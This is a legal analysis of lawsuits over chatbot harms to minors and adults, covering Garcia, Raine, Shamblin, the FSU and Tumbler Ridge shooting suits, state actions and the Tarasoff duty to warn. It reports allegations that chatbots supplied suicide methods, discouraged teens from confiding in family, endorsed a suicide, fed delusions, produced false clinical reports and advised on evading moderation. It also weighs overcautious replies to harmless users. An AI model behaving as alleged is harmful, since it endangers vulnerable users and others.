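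On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most claims to proceed. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, described the central issue in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) as whether the chatbot was a defective product whose foreseeable harms the defendants had a duty to prevent. Florida courts generally recognize a duty when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, and Conway found that Garcia's allegations about the app's release met that test.

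Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. That holding is somewhat narrower than TJLP's account, which also reports that she treated the company's language model as a product. A missing age check would be a defect in the app, so a plaintiff can argue that the company is liable for failing to find out which users are children, without proving that it knew any particular child's age. COPPA doesn't require the operator of a general-audience service to investigate its users' ages, but choosing not to could make the operator liable under product liability law.

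Courts disagree on this. In the California social media litigation, Judge Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let the negligence claim proceed.

According to TJLP, Conway also found sufficient allegations that Google had "actual knowledge of the harms inherent to the social chatbot product." Knowledge that a product is dangerous would not show that Google knew a 14-year-old in Florida was using it, which is closer to what COPPA's test requires.

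In January 2026, about two months after Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in other states. Because the case settled, no jury considered whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order either, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

### The First Amendment defense

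Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that a chatbot's replies are speech and that its users have a right to receive them. The amendment restrains only the government, but defendants can invoke it in private lawsuits because a court uses government power when it awards damages over someone's words. Courts have dismissed suits over songs, films and games on similar grounds, including *McCollum*, a case about music and suicide.

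TJLP overstates the order by presenting it as a holding that the First Amendment does not apply and that the chatbot's output is not protected speech. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which leaves the question open for a later stage or another court. As TJLP acknowledges, she also allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, which would have little purpose if the amendment were irrelevant.

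The argument against First Amendment protection is that a language model strings words together by probability, with no human intending to express anything. According to TJLP, Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 social media case, where Barrett questioned whether the amendment protects an algorithm's output when no human is involved. An operator can answer that its employees choose the training data and write the instructions that shape every reply. It can also argue that readers have a right to receive information regardless of who or what wrote it.

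The First Amendment is a weaker defense against claims about how the company ran its service, such as a missing age check or an alert that never reached a parent, than against claims about a particular sentence the chatbot produced. A family that objects to a sentence is asking the court to penalize words.

Age checks also raise a First Amendment problem because they burden adults who want to read or write anonymously. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify age. But minors have a right to read most of what a general-purpose chatbot writes, so a court might apply stricter scrutiny to a duty to check every chatbot user's age.

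### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. To use this defense, a chatbot operator would have to argue that its model's replies come from others, such as the user who wrote the prompt or the people who wrote the training data. That is hard to argue because, under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider.

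Character.AI had a stronger Section 230 defense than most operators, since its users had created many of the characters. But it did not raise that defense in its motion to dismiss, so the *Garcia* order does not address it.

The Section 230 defense seems weakest when the complaint is that an operator ignored a score from its own classifier. The user wrote the message, but the operator produced the score and decided what to do about it, so a plaintiff can blame that decision without treating the operator as a publisher.

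### What OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged in Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint* from their law firm, Edelson PC, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for school. His questions about geometry, chemistry and the driving rules for teenagers suggested his age. In late fall he began to write about loneliness and anxiety, and later about suicide. The complaint quotes ChatGPT as calling it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and, when he considered leaving a sign that might lead his family to stop him, urged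 him not to.

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for self-harm, violence and sexual content. The complaint gives these figures:

| What OpenAI's systems allegedly recorded | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
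| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |
| Age stored in ChatGPT's memory | 16 |

Despite these flags, OpenAI's systems allegedly never stopped a conversation with Adam. Edelson PC contrasts this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics or the full text of a book. The contrast shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse requests, but it is less helpful for deciding how a careful company should respond to despair, because ending the conversation might leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to. OpenAI's May 2024 instructions told ChatGPT to give such users a space to feel "heard and understood." The family's lawyers interpret this as a way to keep people using the product, but it could also reflect a view about how to treat someone in distress.

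More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so most of the flags were weak evidence on their own. The rise from two or three a week to more than 20 is much stronger evidence. Even then, the classifier could be repeating one mistake, such as flagging a teenager's drafts of a dark novel for months.

How the lawyers obtained the scores also matters. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam "in real-time", but the passage cites no OpenAI record for the figures. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so someone could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. The scores would then show what OpenAI was able to infer, but not what it had inferred while he was alive. If the case reaches trial, OpenAI's logs should show whether its systems scored the messages at the time.

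Another allegation clearly concerns only OpenAI's ability to detect a vulnerable user. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations for warning signs such as growing isolation, which "would have revealed" a user in crisis. The wording implies that OpenAI never ran this analysis on Adam's chats.

The complaint cites OpenAI documentation claiming up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content, but also alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could use that score to argue that its classifier was too unreliable to act on. The family answers that the system already had months of context, and that judging one image in isolation was part of the defect.

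According to the complaint, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on one self-harm measure when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it over several turns of conversation. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Edelson PC further alleges that OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users to clarify their intent. Even if OpenAI did design ChatGPT not to ask such an obvious question, that would be willful blindness under *Global-Tech* only if someone at the company believed that a particular user was very probably in danger. In a negligence claim, however, a jury could find the rule careless regardless of what anyone believed about Adam.

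### OpenAI's defense

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms of use barred people under 18 from using the product without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm. OpenAI also argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that Section 230 protected the company.

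In California, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, though foreseeable misuse may reduce the damages. This weakens OpenAI's misuse argument, because the company could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents. If ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age as 16, OpenAI would also have difficulty relying on its rule about minors, which it apparently did nothing to enforce once it had his age.

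The family's own complaint supports the second argument, because it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes causation harder to prove, but the case can still proceed because a defendant can be liable for making an existing illness worse. Adam's message also left a written record of the risk on OpenAI's servers.

The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it took care, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly did what crisis guidelines usually recommend. But they also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would keep giving the same advice to a 16-year-old who was not following it, while its other replies allegedly made matters worse.

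### What a company's own flags add

Any operator of a capable chatbot could, with some work, detect many suicidal users. That ability helps a plaintiff argue that harm was foreseeable and precautions were feasible, but a stored flag proves several more things.

A flag identifies a user and a date, so it can help show whether a warning would have come early enough to help. In *Raine*, the first flags allegedly came about four months before Adam's death, which would have left time to involve his parents or a doctor. Without dated flags, the family would have to reconstruct what a hypothetical detector would have found, and OpenAI could dispute every step.

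A flag also changes the calculation of reasonable care. For an operator without a detector, the burden of a precaution includes building one, running it and dealing with its mistakes. An operator that already runs a detector on every message already bears most of the expense of building and running it. The remaining burden is acting on flags, for example by having a person review an account with 20 flags in a week. That could still be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI could choose a pattern rare enough to keep the number of reviews manageable.

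The flags are weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind. California allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or approved malicious, oppressive or fraudulent conduct, which can include consciously disregarding people's safety. A score that no one read cannot show that an executive disregarded Adam's safety, so an email showing that executives knew self-harm flags led to no action would be much better evidence.

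OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began rolling out age prediction the following January. California normally bars plaintiffs from using safety measures adopted after an injury to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines could therefore try to use age prediction to show that a safer design was feasible.

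### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. California courts can assign similar lawsuits from different counties to one judge, and in November 2025 other plaintiffs requested this for the cases against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for 12 cases. The combined proceeding is titled ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431).

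Most of the 12 cases concern adults. Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases until a coordination judge was assigned. The pause covered challenges to the complaints, so OpenAI could not get an early ruling on whether the allegations amounted to a legal claim.

By December 2026 the proceeding had reportedly grown to 33 cases. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date. A ruling on a demurrer could decide for all of these plaintiffs whether OpenAI owed its users a duty of care. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco Superior Court that there was little appellate authority on harm from chatbots.

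One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias as a religious boy who liked art and photography and made peace among his friends. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe someone with his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" (a Greek philosophical term for a life lived well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

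*Habib* shows a limit of relying on flags. A classifier trained to find explicit statements about self-harm might give a low score to a conversation about Aristotle and flourishing. Unless Mathias also wrote directly about suicide, his father might have to argue that OpenAI should have built a system that could recognize a harmful pattern in philosophical language. That argument would base OpenAI's duty on its ability to detect such patterns, and OpenAI could respond that the system would also flag thousands of students writing about ethics. Although OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, it might also dispute whether California law applies to a user in Lebanon.

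### Gemini on a school laptop

The user's age was much easier to infer in *Emma v. Google*. A case summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026) describes a 13-year-old who began using Google's AI Mode heavily in December 2025 on a school-issued Chromebook. The chatbot, powered by Google's Gemini model, had appeared in response to an ordinary search. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

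Her parents allege that Gemini persuaded her that she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She survived. The lawyers quote a message in which she wrote "i am a teen" before describing how her mood had changed in three months.

Google is accused of sending no alert to Emma's school or parents. Another company's monitoring software did send alerts, but the school had set it up incorrectly, and they went to a counselor who had left nine months earlier. The former counselor contacted the family, and Emma's father intervened.

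These alerts suggest that software could detect the danger from what Emma typed. They also give Google a possible defense, that the school chose its own monitoring system and failed to maintain it. But EdTech Law Center alleges that Google hides chat records for student accounts that it would show to ordinary account holders, which would make it harder for schools and parents to notice a problem.

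The setting provides much of the evidence about a user's age that would otherwise have to come from a classifier. In the earlier example, a score of 0.82 meant only a 34% chance that the user was a minor, because just one user in ten was. If instead 95% of the people using student accounts on school laptops are minors, the starting odds are 19 to 1, and the same score raises them to about 87 to 1, or 99%. The score adds little here, since the probability is already high before anyone reads a message.

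Emma was 13, so COPPA did not protect her. Her claims include defective design, negligence and a violation of California's SB 243, which gives extra protections to users an operator "knows" are minors. If Google managed her account as a student account, it would have trouble arguing that it didn't know she might be a minor, although some 12th-graders are 18. SB 243 also requires a suicide-prevention protocol, which may fit her case better because it applies to users of any age.

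Google could still argue that AI Mode is a search feature, not a companion chatbot. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes the parents as a North Carolina couple, so Google may also question whether a California statute protects their daughter.

EdTech Law Center dates the filing to November 4, 2026, while The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) dates it to the preceding Monday. Law360 reports that the case moved from state to federal court on November 4, which would fit the earlier date. No court is known to have ruled on the claims.

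### The states' suits against OpenAI

States can challenge how a company treats children in general, while families sue over what happened to one child. Florida's suit against OpenAI brings product liability, negligence and consumer protection claims, and argues in part that the company failed to check ages. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that the suit appeared to be the first of its kind against the company.

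The *Complaint* filed by the Florida Attorney General's Office on June 1, 2026, alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. It also alleges that the free version has no age verification and that the paid version asks for an age but does not check it. Parents receive no alerts unless they link their account to their child's, and they allegedly cannot ask to see what information a child has given ChatGPT.

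The state then argues that OpenAI has actual knowledge under COPPA that children use its service, "[g]iven the widespread reporting on this subject." This is a weak reading of COPPA because news reports can show that ChatGPT has many users under 13 but, like Meta's estimate of its child visitors, do not identify any particular child.

Florida may not need to win that argument. The Florida Attorney General's Office disclaims any federal claim and cites COPPA only as a standard that helps show OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. The disclaimer also helps keep the case in Florida's courts, since a state that sues under COPPA must do so in federal court. Under a state law against unfair practices, general knowledge that children use a product could matter a great deal, because the state is challenging a policy that affects all those children.

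The allegation about age checks also seems out of date. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction more than four months before Florida sued, but the complaint's passage on age verification does not mention it. In a June statement that Fortune (2026) quoted, OpenAI said it believed kids should be treated like kids, "which is why we built age prediction."

Florida could respond that OpenAI's age prediction system was inadequate because, as OpenAI describes it, the system does not look separately for children under 13, and it reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Florida could also compare those errors with OpenAI's marketing. The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a company post for families that presents ChatGPT as safe for teenagers. If OpenAI promised safety by default while knowing that its system missed many teenagers, that knowledge could support a deception claim,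 even if OpenAI could not identify the teenagers it had missed.

According to Bloomberg Law, Florida is asking for an order that would stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from users under 13 without parental consent. To comply, OpenAI would need a way to tell which users are under 13, unless it treated everyone as a child.

Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints are therefore not independent assessments of the evidence.

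According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the suits mainly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, encouraged users to trust it, and failed to disclose known risks. A company can violate consumer protection law in these ways without knowing any user's age, but its assurances to consumers would look worse if evidence showed that it could recognize children and did not protect them. OpenAI told reporters that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

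Oregon followed with its own suit in November, according to Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026). Its chatbot law does not take effect until January 2027, so the state will have to base any claim about OpenAI's past conduct on other law. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a blog post that tracks these cases, gives its author's unofficial count of around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI as of mid-October.

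### Doe v. OpenAI

Bernard and Hendrix's survey includes *Doe v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action that private plaintiffs filed over the company's collection of children's data the day before the eight states sued. The case concerns privacy, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that a chatbot's replies injured anyone. They cannot sue under COPPA, but *Jones v. Google* should help them bring state-law claims if the case stays in the western states.

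In *Garcia*, the missing age check could count as a defect in a product that allegedly injured someone. But in a privacy case like this one, if the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have done more to find out who was a child, OpenAI can respond that a state-law duty to investigate ages would go further than COPPA does. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that children had stated their ages in chats, or that OpenAI had stored an age and kept collecting data without a parent's consent.

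A class action also requires a way to decide who belongs to the class. The court has to approve the class before the plaintiffs can represent other children, many of whom probably gave a false birth date or none at all. Parents could come forward and confirm their children's ages, but OpenAI's own records might identify far more of the children. If OpenAI argues that its records cannot identify them, the class becomes harder to define and OpenAI's claim that it lacked actual knowledge becomes stronger. If the records can identify them, the plaintiffs could use those records both to define the class and to argue that OpenAI already knew.

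## Adults in crisis: whether detecting distress creates a duty

A label that marks an adult as vulnerable can be out of date within hours, whereas an 11-year-old will be under 13 for at least another year. An adult who writes "I can't do this anymore" late at night may be suicidal or just frustrated with a task, and may feel fine by morning. A vulnerability label also has fewer legal consequences than an age label, because no American statute like COPPA imposes duties on a company for knowing that an adult user is vulnerable. California's SB 243 requires a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, and the EU bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, but neither rule depends on what the company knew about a particular adult.

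Adults may also make their own choices, and a competent adult may refuse treatment. A mother has the authority to take her 11-year-old to a doctor, but not her 34-year-old. California lets police and certain professionals hold a person for up to 72 hours, but only if a mental disorder makes them dangerous or unable to meet their basic needs. An operator that thinks an adult user needs help often has no obvious person to tell, and the user may have confided in a chatbot to keep the matter from their family.

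Lawsuits involving adults rest mainly on negligence and product liability. For plaintiffs who argue that the operator should have warned someone, the most important precedent is a case about a psychologist.

### Tarasoff v. Regents

*Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976) concerned Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley. According to the complaint, he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided, with two colleagues' agreement, that Poddar should be committed for observation, and asked the campus police to help.

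Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and told them that nobody should try to confine Poddar. No one warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

The trial court dismissed her parents' suit, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether the alleged facts could support a claim. It held that a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if the therapist *should* have determined this by professional standards. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step.

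The court acknowledged that people ordinarily have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. It relied on the exception for special relationships, and held that the relationship between therapist and patient was enough to create a duty, even though the therapists had no relationship with Tatiana. The campus police had questioned Poddar, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tatiana because they had no special relationship with either of them.

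Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the violence. He opposed holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because psychiatric predictions were so unreliable that he doubted the profession had any standards to apply.

California later narrowed the rule, partly as Mosk had wanted. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighborhood, and he did so within a day. The state Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had threatened no identifiable child. A 1985 statute then protected psychotherapists from liability for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence unless the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. An appeals court later held that a threat relayed by a patient's relative can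 count. However, a therapist who merely should have noticed the danger is now generally not liable.

Two other decisions limit how far a suicidal person's family can rely on *Tarasoff*. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself, though he could still owe her careful treatment. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a 24-year-old had died by suicide after his pastors counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, as counselors who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a professional.

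### How far a chatbot operator resembles a therapist

An operator that detects a threat has a contract with the user, but that doesn't distinguish it from a phone company. Moore, Poddar's therapist, had agreed to treat him and could also try to have him confined. The operator can change what the chatbot writes or close the account, but has little other control over the user. In this respect it looks more like the campus police, who knew about the danger and still had no duty to warn. The comparison with therapy is stronger for a companion chatbot that has spent months encouraging someone to confide in it, and a court could find a special relationship in that case. Under *Nally*, the user's trust would probably not be enough by itself.

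Chatbot operators also differ from therapists in training. The court compared a therapist's judgment with that of other members of the profession, and chatbot operators have no comparable profession. An operator might employ psychiatrists to write its rules, but they would not have examined the user. Mosk's question about which standards apply would be even harder to answer for a safety team than it was for a clinic.

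The operator cannot defeat the analogy just by showing that its predictions are unreliable. Professional associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court accepted that prediction was difficult, but thought the lives that might be saved justified the risk of unnecessary warnings. However, an operator applying the same policy to millions of people could give thousands of unnecessary warnings in a month, while a therapist with 40 patients might give one in a career.

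*Tarasoff* also involved one intended victim whom Moore could have identified and warned. Someone who tells a chatbot about shooting people at an unnamed school has not identified a victim the operator could warn, although the operator could still call the police.

Confidentiality may be less of an obstacle for an operator than for a therapist. California protects what patients tell psychotherapists, except when disclosure is needed to prevent danger. As the court wrote, the "protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Chatbot users have no equivalent privilege. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts some companies' disclosure of users' messages but allows disclosure to the authorities in a life-threatening emergency. Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes a December 2026 order in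 which Judge Jacqueline Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. But being permitted to disclose messages does not oblige an operator to do so, and people may confide in a chatbot because they assume no one will disclose what they say.

### Suits over harm to the user

Zane Shamblin died by suicide at 23. His parents sued OpenAI in Los Angeles in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had caused his mental illness and his death. In Ayanian's account of the complaint, Shamblin told ChatGPT at about 4 a.m. that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with a farewell that included the words "you did good."

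If the allegation in *Shamblin v. OpenAI* is true, Shamblin had stated his intention to kill himself, so little inference was needed, and ChatGPT replied as though the decision were settled. His parents can object to that reply without relying on *Tarasoff*, because they are complaining about what OpenAI's own product did. *Bellah* and *Nally* protect people who failed to warn or refer, and would be less useful to a counselor who had encouraged a suicide. The parents still have to prove causation, and OpenAI could argue that their son had already decided. Their claim that ChatGPT caused his illness may therefore matter more than their objection to its last message.

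A 2026 case presents a harder detection problem. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported in July that a man with bipolar disorder had sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

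People in a manic episode often feel unusually well and may not want help. Their messages can resemble those of an excited entrepreneur or a novelist, and in the published tests, chatbots handled mania and psychosis worse than explicit talk of suicide. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no way to diagnose him, but a chatbot does not need a diagnosis to avoid agreeing that a user has been chosen for a secret mission. Because the man survived, he can testify about how he understood the replies and whether different ones might have stopped him. Shamblin's parents can only infer these things about their son.

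### Suits over harm to other people

Plaintiffs in these cases differ widely in how much they claim OpenAI knew, and those in the Florida State University suits claim relatively little. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people on the campus and wounded six, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging that the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, used ChatGPT to plan the attack. In her complaint, quoted in LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), she argues that OpenAI "should have realized" what the combination of his inputs would lead to.

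This argument from constructive knowledge depends on reading the messages together. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) disputes that they amounted to a warning. Most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters, many people are curious about assassination attempts on a president, and a student might ask what would happen after a campus shooting because he is afraid of one. The magazine also points out that it is unclear whether ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations in later ones. These are good objections to a duty to call the police, but weaker objections to a duty not to give practical help once a single conversation has become alarming. OpenAI, however, denies that ChatGPT encouraged harmful activity and says it gave factual answers available elsewhere.

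OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It says it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The second defense could succeed even if the first failed. By October, OpenAI was seeking dismissal of three suits over the shooting and also arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. No ruling on these motions had been reported by early December. In April, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting, but an investigation does not show whether OpenAI had a civil duty.

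The Soelberg cases concern a victim who was much easier to identify. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their Connecticut home and then killed himself. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, both estates sued in December 2025, hers in state court and his in federal court. The estates allege that ChatGPT spent months confirming his paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was a threat to him.

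OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the similar one in state court, and he refused in April 2026. His ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, but one of his reasons is still relevant. He wrote that the failure-to-warn claims depend on OpenAI's "knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk", and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of his harming his mother. Evidence that OpenAI knew its model could deepen a user's despair might therefore help his estate more than hers.

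In product liability, "failure to warn" usually means that a company did not tell people its product was dangerous, whereas Tatiana's parents in *Tarasoff* meant that nobody told them Poddar was dangerous. OpenAI could therefore have a duty to print a warning about delusions on ChatGPT's sign-up page without having a duty to telephone Suzanne Adams.

The plaintiff in the stalking case, *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (unrelated to the privacy class action with a similar name), alleges that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and produced false clinical reports, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she also alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day, a human reviewer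 with access to chats that named people he was targeting allegedly reviewed the account and decided that the suspension was a mistake. She also says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse and that it took no action.

OpenAI says it suspended his account on April 8, 2026, when it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs and to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction. Such a temporary order prevents possible harm while a case gets started, and it is not a finding that OpenAI owed her a duty. The order was also easy to comply with, since OpenAI had already locked the account.

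If her allegations are true, her claim is stronger than Joshi's on knowledge, because she had identified both the user and herself, a potential victim, to OpenAI. She already feared the man, so she didn't need a warning about him. She wanted OpenAI to stop supplying him with a tool, which would be a less demanding duty than the one *Tarasoff* imposed.

Of the suits against OpenAI, those over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that the company knew the most. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated telling the police, but the company decided against it. She later opened a second account.

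Survivors, victims' families and the province have sued in California. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in* (Bond, 2026) reports that other plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team for the decision. OpenAI denies their claims. The alleged sequence resembles what happened at the Berkeley hospital, where Moore wanted action and Powelson stopped it.

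*OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reported that OpenAI first argued, in September, that the cases belong in British Columbia. In a motion that became public in December, OpenAI addressed *Tarasoff* directly, denying that it had the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person." According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her requests and had urged her over 500 times to seek professional help.

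On existing law, OpenAI has the stronger argument about the duty to warn. It was not treating her, and descriptions of gun violence do not necessarily identify a victim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologized for not alerting the police, but his apology does not create a legal duty. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the court in *Tarasoff* extended an old exception to a new relationship, and that people had reviewed this account, so OpenAI had much more than a classifier score to go on. No court had ruled on the question by early December 2026. If ChatGPT also advised her on evading OpenAI's moderation, as Mother Jones reported, the plaintiffs have a separate complaint about ChatGPT's responses.

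### Three possible duties

These suits often combine demands that should be considered separately. An operator that detects distress or danger might have to change the chatbot's reply, offer the user help, or alert someone else. The operator should be more certain before acting when a mistake would do the user more harm.

Suppose acting on a correct alarm prevents harm worth *B*, and acting on a false alarm does harm worth *C*. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is correct, acting does more good than harm when

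*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* is 100 for all three duties, and the harm to a user is 1 from a needlessly cautious reply, 5 from an unwanted referral to a crisis line, and 100 from an unwarranted police visit. The minimum probabilities are then about 1%, 5% and 50%.

Suppose a service has 10 million adult users, of whom 1,000 are in immediate danger in a given week. A loose detector identifies 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, or about 50,000 people, so about 1.6% of its flags are correct. A strict detector identifies 500 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people, so about a third of its flags are correct.

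| Duty | Minimum probability | Loose detector (1.6%) | Strict detector (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reply | 1% | Enough | Enough |
| Offer help | 5% | Not enough | Enough |
| Alert someone else | 50% | Not enough | Not enough |

The figures are invented, and the result for alerts depends heavily on them. If an alert prevented ten times as much harm as a better reply, its minimum would fall to about 9%, and the strict detector would justify it. The *Tarasoff* court reasoned roughly this way when it weighed a life against what it called uncertain and conjectural damage to the patient. But with the strict detector, the operator would also send the police to about 1,000 people a week who were in no danger.

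A duty to change the chatbot's reply has the firmest legal basis, since it follows from the ordinary duty not to injure people through one's own conduct. It requires little evidence about the user's condition, because a chatbot can stop endorsing a delusion without a finding that the user is ill. False alarms still affect users, however. A crime novelist may get evasive answers while writing a murder scene, or a widow may get a scripted reply when she writes that she wants to be with her husband again.

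A single offer of help is a small burden on the user, but someone with long-standing depression may conclude after the twentieth that the chatbot is trying to get rid of them. Frequent intervention can also drive away people who are dangerous. OpenAI told the court that Van Rootselaar, after a series of cautious replies, complained about the newer version of ChatGPT and said she would use another AI model. Her use then fell by more than 90%, according to OpenAI. The company cites this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but the drop also means it would have seen much less of what she wrote afterward. *Nally* weighs against a common-law duty to refer adults to professionals, so the clearest duties of this kind come from statutes such as SB 243.

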